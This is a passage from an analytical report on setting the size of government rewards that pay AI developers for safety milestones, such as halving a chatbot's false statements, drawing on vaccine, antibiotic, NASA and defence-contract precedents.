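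Delaney advises using a reputable funding body with very little risk of bankruptcy. The signal of intent that the ZEW proposal asks of the EU may persuade developers to answer a survey but not to spend $120 million. An independent trustee could hold the money from the start, with instructions to pay when the tester certifies the result. The contract should also set the test and its pass mark in advance, because a funder who could raise the pass mark later could avoid paying without breaching the contract.

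A reader of Delaney's post proposed a prize that depends heavily on such trust. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well. The first jury would decide after one year and the last after ten. Later juries would know more about which work had mattered. But the prize fund would need $1 billion, and a team could wait a decade for its last payment without knowing how future juries would judge its work.

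Deadlines need to be believable too. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer late setbacks. Under the best contract, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling and extending the project, but a sponsor that can't commit to this gives the contractor more time. A developer that expects an extension has less reason to finish on time, so a funder who would be reluctant to cancel should instead announce how much the reward will fall for each month of delay.

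### When costs change faster than the contract

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A reward could therefore be the right size when the funder announces it and soon become too generous.

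These are prices for running models, and only part of the cost of safety work will fall with them. Suppose $20 million of the $60 million in the running example is for computing and the rest is for staff and delayed sales. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms. If the computing cost fell at that rate for two years, the work would cost $42 million, and the minimum reward would drop from $150 million to $106 million. Even if computing became free, the minimum reward would be $100 million.

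If the developer's chance of passing without the extra work also rises, from 0.2 to 0.4, the minimum reward becomes $211 million despite the lower cost. A reward fixed at $150 million would then be too small to make the extra work worthwhile for the developer, and the funder would still have a 40% chance of paying it.

Costs can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the newest and best models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. So a milestone with a fixed standard of usefulness will probably get cheaper to reach, but one that requires the model to keep up with the best on the market may get more expensive.

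#### Expiry dates

The simplest protection is to let the reward lapse on a fixed date, shortly before developers would probably reach the milestone without it. The chatbot contract's two-year deadline is an example. An expiry date limits how long the funder can overpay, but it doesn't adjust the reward for changes in cost before then. It may also lead developers that start late or fall behind to give up well before the date.

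#### Indexing to the price of computing

The funder could instead link the reward to the rental price of AI chips. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, has announced plans for futures based on published indexes of the hourly rent for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Campbell reports in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the futures did not have regulatory approval in time for their planned launch in early October. A milestone contract could use the indexes even if nobody trades the futures.

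But chip rents have been rising while the price of AI performance has fallen. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had doubled since February, and that the rent for the older H100 had risen 63 per cent in a month. In the running example, if rents doubled and the developer used the same number of chips, the work would cost $80 million and the minimum reward would rise to $200 million. Indexing the whole reward to rents would raise it to $300 million, while indexing only the computing share would raise it to the correct $200 million. If better algorithms had meanwhile cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds, however, the minimum reward would be only $133 million.

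An index of algorithmic progress would fix that, but there is no agreed measure to base it on. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The price of achieving a given test score is a poor substitute because it falls at different rates for different scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on one science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Indexing makes sense mainly when computing is most of the cost and the developer must rent a known number of chips.

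#### Resetting milestones that have not opened

The funder can also wait to fix each milestone's reward until it invites developers to start work on that milestone. Developers that have already begun then face no risk of a cut to that reward, and the funder can use up-to-date costs to set later ones.

A developer will allow for this when it decides whether to start. In the three-stage example, suppose everyone expects the costs of the second and third stages to halve, and the funder to cut those rewards accordingly, to $47 million and $100 million. Because later stages would then bring the developer less profit, the first reward would have to rise from $40 million to $53 million. The expected payment would still fall from $68 million to $51 million. But if the funder announced the original three rewards and cut the last two without warning, later developers would trust its promises less.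 The funder should publish the rule for resetting rewards at the start, along with a minimum for each reward.

For most programmes, I would combine expiry dates with resets, since together they need no index and leave the reward for current work alone.

### Teaching developers to hold back

Resetting rewards can encourage a developer to hide its success if the funder infers costs from how quickly the developer succeeds. Suppose a developer has finished the work for a $150 million milestone. If it submits its model now, the funder will conclude that its costs are low and offer $150 million for the next milestone. If it waits a year, the funder will offer $200 million. The next milestone requires another $60 million of work, and the developer has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so waiting raises its expected profit on that milestone from $30 million to $60 million. Even after discounting both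 rewards at 10 per cent for the year's delay, the developer gains about $11 million by waiting.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Wolf studies it in a two-stage project that may turn out to be impossible. A late success in the first stage makes the funder more pessimistic, so it offers a larger bonus for the second. A developer that has been idle knows its delay is not evidence about the project, and gains from the funder's mistake. The best contract therefore gives larger total rewards for early success. It rewards a very early success only with a longer deadline in the second stage, and includes more immediate cash the later the first success comes. Holding all the money until the end is no longer best, because a valuable second stage increases the gain from delaying the first.

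Wolf also finds that the funder should sometimes hire someone else for the second stage if the first success comes late, since a developer that expects to be replaced has less to gain from waiting. Competition also discourages waiting. If only the first to pass wins the $150 million, an 8 per cent chance that a rival will pass during the year is enough to make hiding the result unprofitable. With a single developer, the funder could add an $11 million bonus for passing in the first year, or base the next reward on independent engineers' estimates rather than on how fast the developer worked.

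## What earlier programmes paid and what they got

Other fields have more experience than AI with fixed payments for results. Donors have used them to get vaccines to poor countries, and the US government has used them for spacecraft and weapons. The amounts paid are mostly public, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without the money.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

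In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. Vaccine makers had a market worth $5–6 billion in richer countries, but little reason to build factories for countries that might not be able to pay. That year, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an *advance market commitment*, a promise to top up the price of suitable vaccines for low-income countries.

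The calculation behind the $1.5 billion is in the *Framework Document* (2006) by the World Bank and GAVI, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines. The World Bank hired consultants to model the decision a vaccine company would face. They estimated the company's sales and costs in each year, weighted them by the chance that the vaccine would get that far, and discounted them at 10 per cent a year. The total is the *expected net present value*. A company that cares only about average returns should go ahead if this is zero or more. The planners wanted a commitment large enough to bring it to at least zero for the first three companies, and settled on $1.5 billion over nine or ten years, worth $860 million in 2006.

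Two of the companies already had vaccines for richer markets in late trials. For these, the planners counted only the extra cost of supplying poor countries, mainly the cost of factory capacity. The third company was likely to be a manufacturer from a developing country, so the commitment had to cover its full development costs. The planners also tested slower demand, higher production costs and a two-year delay. They judged that $1.5 billion would still be enough if some of their assumptions proved optimistic, but perhaps not if three or four were wrong at once.

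*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the contracts that followed. All three economists had helped to design the programme. Poor countries were projected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply a share of these doses for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, secured the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. GSK and Pfizer each started with 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent, so each could collect $225 million from the fund on top of about $1.05 billion in sales at the capped price. The fund paid the $225 million as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of each company's doses.

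The link to capacity was important because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors could have kept its factory small and still collected all the money, only more slowly.

#### What the money changed

By 2020, more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The planners had expected to reach 70–100 million children and prevent 500,000–700,000 deaths. These figures don't measure how much of the vaccine's success was due to the programme.

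Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) concludes that the programme had very little influence on research and development. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines became available about when the companies had expected before the programme began. If the donors had offered a reward for licensing a vaccine, they would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway. However, the evaluators found that the commitment led both companies to expand production capacity beyond what they had already planned.

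Other money and campaigns also helped. By March 2015 the fund had paid $851 million, and GAVI had provided another $1.18 billion for the vaccine. Earlier campaigns had made governments more aware of the disease, and the WHO had strongly recommended vaccination. For these reasons, the evaluators did not credit the results to the commitment alone or calculate a return on the $1.5 billion.

Kremer and colleagues also say that they lack a valid comparison for the whole programme. They make a partial comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in GAVI countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison can't separate the effect of the commitment from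 the effects of other differences between the two vaccines, and an outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, recommended further checks on the paper's estimates.

The programme also shows that saving money for later winners can do harm. UNICEF, which ran the purchasing, held back part of the expected demand, hoping to attract a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have, and shortages delayed some countries' vaccination programmes, especially in 2012 and 2013. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019, after receiving substantial push funding. Its reported price of $2 a dose suggests that waiting for a competitor had some value, but children went without vaccine in the meantime.

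#### Whether the donors paid too much

The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the designers knew too little about production costs to negotiate well and that a price below $3.50 might have been enough. Kremer and colleagues partly agree. Both companies kept supplying after the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

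They still defend the higher price, because a refusal would have been far worse than an overpayment. The strength of this argument depends on what else the money could have bought. They compare $3.50 with an offer of $2. If the donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per person in GAVI countries, the lower offer would have been better only if the risk of refusal was no more than 1.5 per cent. If other health programmes could have provided a healthy year for $150, the lower offer would have been better at any risk up to 25 per cent.

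Kremer and colleagues add that production cost is the wrong benchmark for the price. A company also has to pay for its factory, and it may fear that a low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand a discount.

#### A product close to completion

All this evidence comes from what Kremer and colleagues call a "technologically close" target. Clinical trials had already shown that such vaccines worked, so the donors mainly lacked information about costs. For a distant target, such as a vaccine not yet invented, the funder may not know whether the technology can work at all. Reserving money for later entrants is also riskier for a distant target, because it weakens the incentive to be first. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, using a formal model, that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage of development.

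They suggest that a distant target might bring larger benefits, but political pressure favours close ones, because companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby and politicians want results while they are still in office. A funder of AI safety will face similar pressure to reward milestones that developers are about to reach anyway.

### How large an antibiotic reward must be

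New antibiotics sell in small volumes, so a company that earns money only from sales may never recover its costs. Outterson (2021) concludes in *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines* that governments need to add several billion dollars, minus any grants for clinical development, to the worldwide revenue of a highly innovative antibiotic. If the company's income did not depend on sales volume at all, the reward would have to be $2.2 billion to $4.8 billion. Outterson argues that earlier reports, including the WHO's and Boston Consulting Group's, set the figure too low.

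A paper from TATFAR, a transatlantic task force on antibiotic resistance, cites a far smaller number, Sharma and Towse's suggestion that an expected net present value of about $200 million might be enough to secure investment. For comparison, it puts the figure for neurological and musculoskeletal drugs at $720 million to more than $1.15 billion.

The $200 million is a net present value, meaning the average profit in today's money after allowing for projects that fail. The billions are the reward, which arrives years later and goes only to successful projects.

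Suppose a drug has to pass three stages of two years each. The stages cost $20 million, $40 million and $100 million, which the company pays at the start of each, and the chances of passing them are 30, 50 and 60 per cent. The company has a 9 per cent chance of finishing, and its only income is the reward. (These figures are invented.)

| What the reward has to do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cover the costs of a company starting the last stage | $202 million |
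| Cover the costs of a company starting the first stage | $791 million |
| The same, if a grant pays for the first stage | $397 million |
| The same without a grant, if the company discounts at 15% a year instead of 10% | $968 million |
| Give a company starting the first stage an expected net present value of $200 million | $4.7 billion |

All five rewards are for the same drug. Published estimates can therefore differ widely even when their authors agree about the science, because the estimates may start at different stages, use different discount rates or allow for different profits. A funder borrowing a figure from another field should check these choices first.

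In the table, a $20 million grant paid in advance for early work cuts the reward by almost $400 million, because the company would otherwise have to spend that money long before it knew whether it would win anything. If the company and the funder both discount at 10 per cent, the grant saves the funder nothing on average, but it greatly reduces the sum the funder has to promise.

The UK instead pays for new antibiotics by subscription, basing payments on a drug's added value to the health service and not on the amount sold (Outterson and Rex 2023, *Global Pull Incentives for Better Antibacterials*). OHE's *Incentivising New Antibiotics* proposes a similar joint scheme for many countries. A value-based payment is closer to the most a funder should pay than to the least a company would accept, so it could be far more than the company needs, or too little. Outterson judges that the amounts in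 the UK pilot are well within the range of an effective reward. When Outterson and Rex wrote, it was still unclear whether the payments would revive antibiotic development.

Outterson's figure, in the billions, is also a worldwide total, which several governments could share. An AI safety technique that developers everywhere could use would benefit many countries too, so a single government might reasonably offer only its share and look for partners.

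### NASA's commercial crew agreements

NASA paid several companies different amounts to develop spacecraft that could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In the second round, in 2011, Boeing's agreement was worth $92.3 million, Sierra Nevada's $80 million, SpaceX's $75 million and Blue Origin's $22 million, according to NASA (2015). Three other companies signed agreements that came with no money.

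The agreements also included optional milestones with prices negotiated in advance. NASA later used these to pay Boeing another $20.6 million and Sierra Nevada another $25.6 million to speed up their work. Such options let a funder buy more progress from whoever is doing well without reopening negotiations.

In 2012 NASA signed larger agreements with Boeing ($460 million), SpaceX ($440 million) and Sierra Nevada ($212.5 million), ExecutiveGov reported. NASA later added and funded more milestones for all three companies. The published file for one of these agreements, NASA's *SpaceX Commercial Crew Integrated Capability (CCiCap) Space Act Agreement* (2017), lists six amendments, so even a fixed payment schedule can need regular changes.

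These agreements paid for progress on designs, and NASA needed further contracts to get spacecraft it could use. It spent $30 million on plans for certifying the vehicles, and in 2014 gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts worth $6.9 billion, according to West East Space. Sierra Nevada did not get one. Its earlier agreements, worth at least $318 million, had kept a third company competing for several years but had not given NASA a spacecraft to carry crew.

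The unfunded agreements are the most useful evidence on how large a reward needs to be. Three companies signed up in 2011 for no payment, and in 2012 Blue Origin agreed to continue without further funding. They may have wanted NASA's advice or a chance at the later contracts, which were worth almost five times as much as all the earlier awards listed here. If a developer expects a large contract to follow, a small early reward may be enough. But these agreements don't show how much extra work the companies did because of them.

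NASA's specialists helped the companies and also judged whether the companies had met their milestones. This let NASA follow the work closely, but some of the judges had a stake in the project's success. An AI safety funder could still send experts to help a developer, as long as someone else ran the final test.

### Fees for contractors that missed their targets

The US Department of Defense uses two kinds of performance payment. Officials decide an *award fee* by judging the contractor's work, while a formula sets an *incentive fee* from measured results such as cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined a sample of 93 contracts. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) estimates that the department paid $8 billion in award fees on the contracts GAO studied, regardless of how the projects turned out. The median contractor received 90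 per cent of the available money. Contractors got nothing in only 1 per cent of evaluation periods.

Four major programmes had large overruns and still paid most of their fees:

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to the main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $203 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $849 million | 91% |
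| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High | 99.5% | over 12 months | $160 million | 74% |

Part of the reason was what the department chose to reward. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee ($28 million) depended on management matters such as how responsive the contractor was and whether its paperwork was accurate and on time. A contractor could do well on all of these and still deliver the ship late. Many contracts also paid a large part of the fee for merely satisfactory work.

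NASA had similar problems. GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) describes a contract for an Earth-observation data system that finished more than two years late. Nextgov's *GAO* (2007) reported that NASA paid 97 per cent of the available fee, $103.2 million, although the cost had risen from $766 million to $1.2 billion. Another contract divided three measures of performance into 108 smaller ones, so no single failure could matter much. A later audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General identified $69.7 million in incorrect payments and questioned costs.

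#### Second chances

On about half of the award-fee contracts, the Department of Defense let contractors try again for money they had failed to earn. GAO estimates that this *rollover* made $669 million available a second time. Officials thought it gave them continued influence over the contractor. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that Congress cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter by almost $65 million because of rolled-over fees.

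Rollover can also give a contractor a reason to wait. The developer in the running example will do its $60 million of work for a reward of $150 million if it has only one attempt. If the funder offers the same reward again after a failure, the developer expects to gain $54 million by skipping the work the first time, but only $42 million by doing it. The funder would have to raise the reward to $225 million to get the work done at the first attempt. A funder should therefore decide whether to allow a second attempt before setting the reward.

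#### When the department did tie money to results

The contractor for the Airborne Laser, a missile-defence weapon, had received 95 per cent of the available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002 the department made a new fee of $73.6 million depend entirely on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the target and received none of the new fee.

Under a contract for another missile-defence system, the contractor would receive $25 million if one of the first two flight tests succeeded, but would give the department a $15 million credit if the missile missed its target. The contractor would therefore be $40 million better off with a success than a failure, although the department would pay only $25 million for a success. The refundable deposit described earlier would work the same way in an AI contract.

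Formula-based incentive fees matched results more closely, but didn't reliably improve them. GAO reviewed 27 contracts with these fees and found that about half had gone over their target price or probably would. On a contract to destroy chemical weapons, the contractor missed the third of four paid milestones and the programme fell more than a year behind. The department blamed technical problems that no contract terms could have prevented. Earlier research found that contractors often cared more about winning future government work than about earning a little more profit on the current contract.

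The projects might have gone even worse without the fees, and the department's own planning caused some of the problems. But the department had collected no data that could show whether contracts with these fees did better than others, so it couldn't say what its $8 billion had bought. The funder of a safety milestone should record each developer's test scores and plans before announcing the reward, because they will be much harder to reconstruct later.

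Judges can also fail work that should have passed. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs large technology contests, reportedly changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the objective criteria but failed a subjective judgement at the end, and XPRIZE awarded no grand prize. Developers who think this could happen to them will see a higher risk of a false fail and want a larger reward. Any condition that needs judgement should therefore come before the expensive work, or carry a separate and smaller payment.

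### How the US government pays for AI in 2026

Savan Kong, a former Defense Department official, describes the government's current arrangements in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*. Three kinds of payment are in use:

- **By use.** Under a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, federal agencies pay for ChatGPT by the token, a unit of text that the model reads or writes, at a 50 per cent discount.
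- **Up to a cap.** In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.
- **By savings.** In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI office began a pilot that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate.

None of these ties payment to a safety result. Kong also found no agreement that prices access to a model by the results it produces. He was writing about value for money, not safety, so his search doesn't rule out a contract that pays for safety.

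A government that pays by the token pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. Kong cites a CNN report that a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air before officials looked closely at the claim. A vendor also earns more when its model uses more tokens, so it gains nothing directly from getting the answer right the first time.

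The savings pilot is the closest of the three to a milestone contract, because the vendor is paid only if something improves. But the government still has to know what it would have spent otherwise, just as it would have to estimate the progress a developer would make without a reward. Past budgets can help with estimating costs, but there may be no such record for a safety milestone, especially if the hazard has never caused harm.

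An executive order from April 2026 makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the government's preferred way to buy, which in principle makes a safety milestone easier to fit into a federal contract. Kong recommends that large AI contracts name the measure, the starting level and an independent party to do the measuring. A lack of testing capacity may be a bigger obstacle. The government's testing centre for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get $27 million in fiscal year 2027 under the president's budget request, but no more than $15 million under the House appropriators' proposal. The larger figure is less than a fifth of the $150 million reward in the running example.

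### What carries over to AI

An AI safety funder can use the vaccine planners' method but not their numbers. The planners could use industry benchmarks for the time, cost and chance of success of each stage of vaccine development. AI safety work has no comparable track record, so a funder using the same formula will have to rely much more on small trials and estimates from independent engineers. The $1.5 billion is also a poor guide to the size of an AI reward, because it paid for factories to make vaccines that companies had already developed for other buyers, whereas much AI safety work still has to be invented.

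The planners also had more time than an AI funder will have. They began in 2005, launched the programme in 2009 and signed the first supply contracts in 2010. Over five years, an AI test can become useless and a developer's costs can change completely, so the funder will need to prepare faster and accept a rougher estimate.

The vaccine programme also required poor countries to pay a small part of the price, so the fund spent nothing on a vaccine that no country wanted. A funder could similarly pay part of an AI safety reward only after customers had started using the safer model. This would protect against a model that passes the usefulness test but is too frustrating for everyday work. But it would favour companies that already have many customers, so it suits a contract with one company better than an open race.

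Developers may have a fear similar to the vaccine makers' fear about prices. A company that proves a safety standard is achievable may expect regulators to make it compulsory for all its models. It would then want a reward large enough to cover the future cost of complying as well as the work itself. The funder could reduce this worry by saying in advance how the government intends to use the results, although it may not be able to bind future regulators.

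GAO's findings largely apply to AI because they concern the funder's behaviour more than the technology. Officials who have worked with a contractor for years find it hard to withhold money, particularly when they need the contractor for the next project. A government that relies on a few AI companies for its own systems will be in the same position. It can make withholding money easier by having an independent tester decide whether a milestone has been met, using a single published standard and with no power to grant partial rewards for effort.

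## Setting the reward for one contract from start to finish

Suppose a government agency wants an AI company to halve the false statements its chatbot makes within two years. Only one company is suitable, so the agency has to work out an offer from its own estimates. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the milestone with the extra work | 0.6 |
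| Chance of reaching it without the extra work | 0.2 |
| False passes | 5% |
| False fails | 15% |
| Cost of the work, including $35 million of profit lost to delay | $80 million |
| Commercial gain to the developer from reaching the milestone | $50 million |
| Cost to the public of each dollar the agency pays | $1.30 |
| Value of the milestone to the public | $1 billion or $2 billion |

### Writing the milestone

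The current chatbot answers 85 of every 100 hidden test questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 5. To earn the reward, a new model must get no more than 5 wrong. The questions explicitly ask for facts, so a short story written on request doesn't count as a false statement. Rehse, Valet and Walter attach the same condition to their own example.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess partly because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A contract that counts only wrong answers would encourage models to say "I don't know" too often, so the gate requires at least 85 correct answers out of 100.

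Two of OpenAI's models show why the gate has to be strict. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini got 75 per cent of the questions in one factual test wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26 per cent wrong. But the newer model declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for o4-mini, and its share of correct answers fell from 24 to 22 per cent. It would easily have met a target of halving false statements without getting any more questions right.

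Most users would still be better off with the newer model. The agency could reasonably allow a loss of two correct answers in 100, but then it should expect the work to cost much less than $80 million. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that developers can trade some accuracy for fewer wrong answers by changing how much training rewards a model for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

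The gate also forbids any increase in refusals on everyday tasks. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist, and found that the models most likely to decline those questions also tended to decline more questions about real things.

#### Which errors to count

The measure has to be exact, because common measures of false statements can give different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its answers that weren't correct. The current chatbot's rate is 67 per cent (10 out of 15). Suppose one new model learns five of the missing answers, while another learns nothing but declines five more questions:

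| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot | 85 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Learns five answers | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Declines five more questions | 85 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Both new models give half as many wrong answers, but only the model that learned nothing halves the hallucination rate. The contract should therefore measure wrong answers as a share of all questions.

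A long answer can contain several errors, so errors can be measured per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. If each response contains ten independent claims, halving the share of wrong claims from 10 to 5 per cent reduces the share of responses with an error only from 65 to 40 per cent.

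#### Faulty questions

The test has 5,000 questions, enough to remove nearly all the effect of luck. The assumed error rates of 5 and 15 per cent therefore reflect faults in the test's questions, grading and security. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3 per cent of the questions in that factual test are faulty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a grader can also mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from the list of accepted answers.

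If every answer to 3 per cent of the agency's questions were marked wrong, the current chatbot's measured error rate would be 12.7 per cent, and that of a model that had truly halved its errors would be 7.9 per cent. The measured fall would be only 38 per cent, so the developer would fail the milestone. To halve the measured rate, it would have to cut its true error rate to about 3.5 per cent. A false-fail rate of 15 per cent is realistic only if independent experts check the questions before anyone signs the contract.

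### The smallest reward

If the developer does the work, it collects the reward 53 per cent of the time: 51 per cent from reaching the milestone and passing, and 2 per cent from falling short and passing anyway. Without the work it collects 21 per cent of the time. The work also raises its chance of the $50 million commercial gain by 0.4. With amounts in millions, the effort condition is

0.4(0.8R + 50) = 80,

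which gives a reward of $187.5 million. The expected payment is about $99 million.

At a reward of exactly $187.5 million, the developer expects to gain $49 million whether or not it does the work, so a real offer should be slightly higher.

The equation assumes that customers notice the better model even if it fails the test by mistake. If they respond only to the certificate, false fails reduce the commercial gain too, and the reward has to be $200 million. Some buyers probably respond to published scores. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggests that the lowest hallucination score could be a significant selling point, and says Gemini 4 Carbon has it. But Artificial Analysis puts Carbon first on a different measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, at 4 per cent compared with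 Carbon's 11 per cent.

### Choosing when the cost is uncertain

The agency isn't sure that the work costs $80 million. Suppose independent engineers think $50 million, $80 million and $140 million are equally likely. The minimum rewards for those costs are about $94 million, $187.5 million and $375 million.

| Reward | Costs at which the developer does the work | Chance of success | Expected payment | Net gain if success is worth $1bn | Net gain if success is worth $2bn |
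|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $94m | $50m | 33% | $30m | $95m | $228m |
| $187.5m | $50m or $80m | 47% | $79m | **$163m** | $430m |
| $375m | Any of the three | 60% | $199m | $142m | **$542m** |

The net gain is the value of the additional chance of success, minus $1.30 for every dollar the agency expects to pay. Raising the reward from $187.5 million to $375 million adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of success and $155 million to the public's expected cost. The higher reward is therefore better only if success is worth more than about $1.16 billion. If people rely on 200 million of the chatbot's answers a year for three years, this means the higher reward is better only if false statements cost more than about $39 each on average.

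If the agency knew the true cost before making its offer, its average net gain for a $1 billion milestone would rise from $163 million to $249 million. It could spend up to $66 million to learn the cost and still break even. A small paid trial would cost far less, but it would probably only narrow the range of possible costs.

A refundable deposit could change the choice of reward. If the $187.5 million offer includes the returned deposit, the deposit should be $39.4 million, which is what the developer could expect to collect by signing and doing nothing. The deposit lowers the agency's expected net payment to a developer that does the work from $99 million to $60 million. If the agency sets the deposit for each reward this way, the $375 million offer becomes the best one once success is worth more than $780 million. But that offer needs a deposit of about $79 million, which might deter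 all but the largest companies.

### Checking for gaming

Suppose the developer can skip the work and spend $20 million gaming the test, which would raise the false-pass rate from 5 to 45 per cent. At a reward of $187.5 million, it would expect to gain $89 million, compared with $49 million from honest work. Gaming is therefore more profitable than honest work unless inspectors catch at least 59 per cent of the undeserved passes and the agency refuses to pay for them.

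Inspectors must catch about 65 per cent of undeserved passes to deter a developer that has done the work and fallen short, so the agency should plan for that figure. For the larger reward, $375 million, they must catch 77 per cent. If they can catch only 70 per cent, that reward is unsafe even for a $2 billion milestone, unless the agency also delays part of the payment.

A delay also helps if the errors come back. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, to give shorter, less flattering answers. By OpenAI's own measurements, the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures, though fewer than August's model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). A developer could undo a certified improvement in the same way, without meaning to cheat.

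The agency could hold back half the reward for a year and pay it only if the version customers are then using still passes. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this raises the total reward from $187.5 million to about $196 million, provided the developer is confident that its later models will meet the standard.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the contract with a known cost of $80 million. The last column gives the minimum value the milestone must have for the contract to be worth offering.

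| Assumption changed | Minimum reward | Expected payment | Least the milestone must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $188m | $99m | $323m |
| Chance without the work: 0.1 | $138m | $73m | $189m |
| Chance without the work: 0.3 | $271m | $144m | $622m |
| Chance without the work: 0.4 | $438m | $232m | $1,507m |
| Chance with the work: 0.5 | $271m | $122m | $528m |
| Chance with the work: 0.7 | $138m | $84m | $218m |
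| Cost: $50m | $94m | $50m | $161m |
| Cost: $140m | $375m | $199m | $646m |
| False passes: 15% | $214m | $122m | $397m |
| False fails: 30% | $231m | $102m | $330m |
| Commercial gain: none | $250m | $133m | $431m |
| Commercial gain: $100m | $125m | $66m | $215m |
| Cost of a public dollar: $1 | $188m | $99m | $248m |
| Cost of a public dollar: $2 | $188m | $99m | $497m |

The chance of reaching the milestone without the extra work matters most. If that chance is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the milestone must be worth almost five times as much to justify the contract. A milestone worth $1 billion doesn't justify it if the chance is above about 0.36.

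Misjudging the chance without the work can also ruin an offer that looked sensible. Suppose the cost is uncertain again, the milestone is worth $1 billion, and the agency offers $187.5 million because it believes this chance is 0.2. If the chance is really 0.3, the developer does the work only if it costs $50 million, and the agency's expected net gain falls from $163 million to $10 million. If the chance is 0.4, the developer doesn't do the work at any of the three costs, and the public loses $90 million on average.

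#### How likely is a halving without a reward?

Recent evidence suggests that 0.2 could be much too low. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, a model it replaced in ChatGPT, on all three sets of prompts tested. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced errors by over 60 per cent on medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30 per cent on the other two sets. So Sol would have met a target of halving errors on every set, in an ordinary product update.

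These results may overstate the progress. One set consisted of conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and a new model tends to do better on questions chosen because older ones got them wrong. But Sol improved similarly on prompts representing ordinary fact-heavy conversations. OpenAI also did the testing itself, using a language model with web access to find the errors.

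Other faults have also faded without a reward from a public funder. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes how researchers retested 50 widely cited traits of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, after an average of about 16 months, which is shorter than this two-year contract. Three had become more pronounced. The analysis was not peer reviewed, and well-known faults may attract more repair work than obscure ones.

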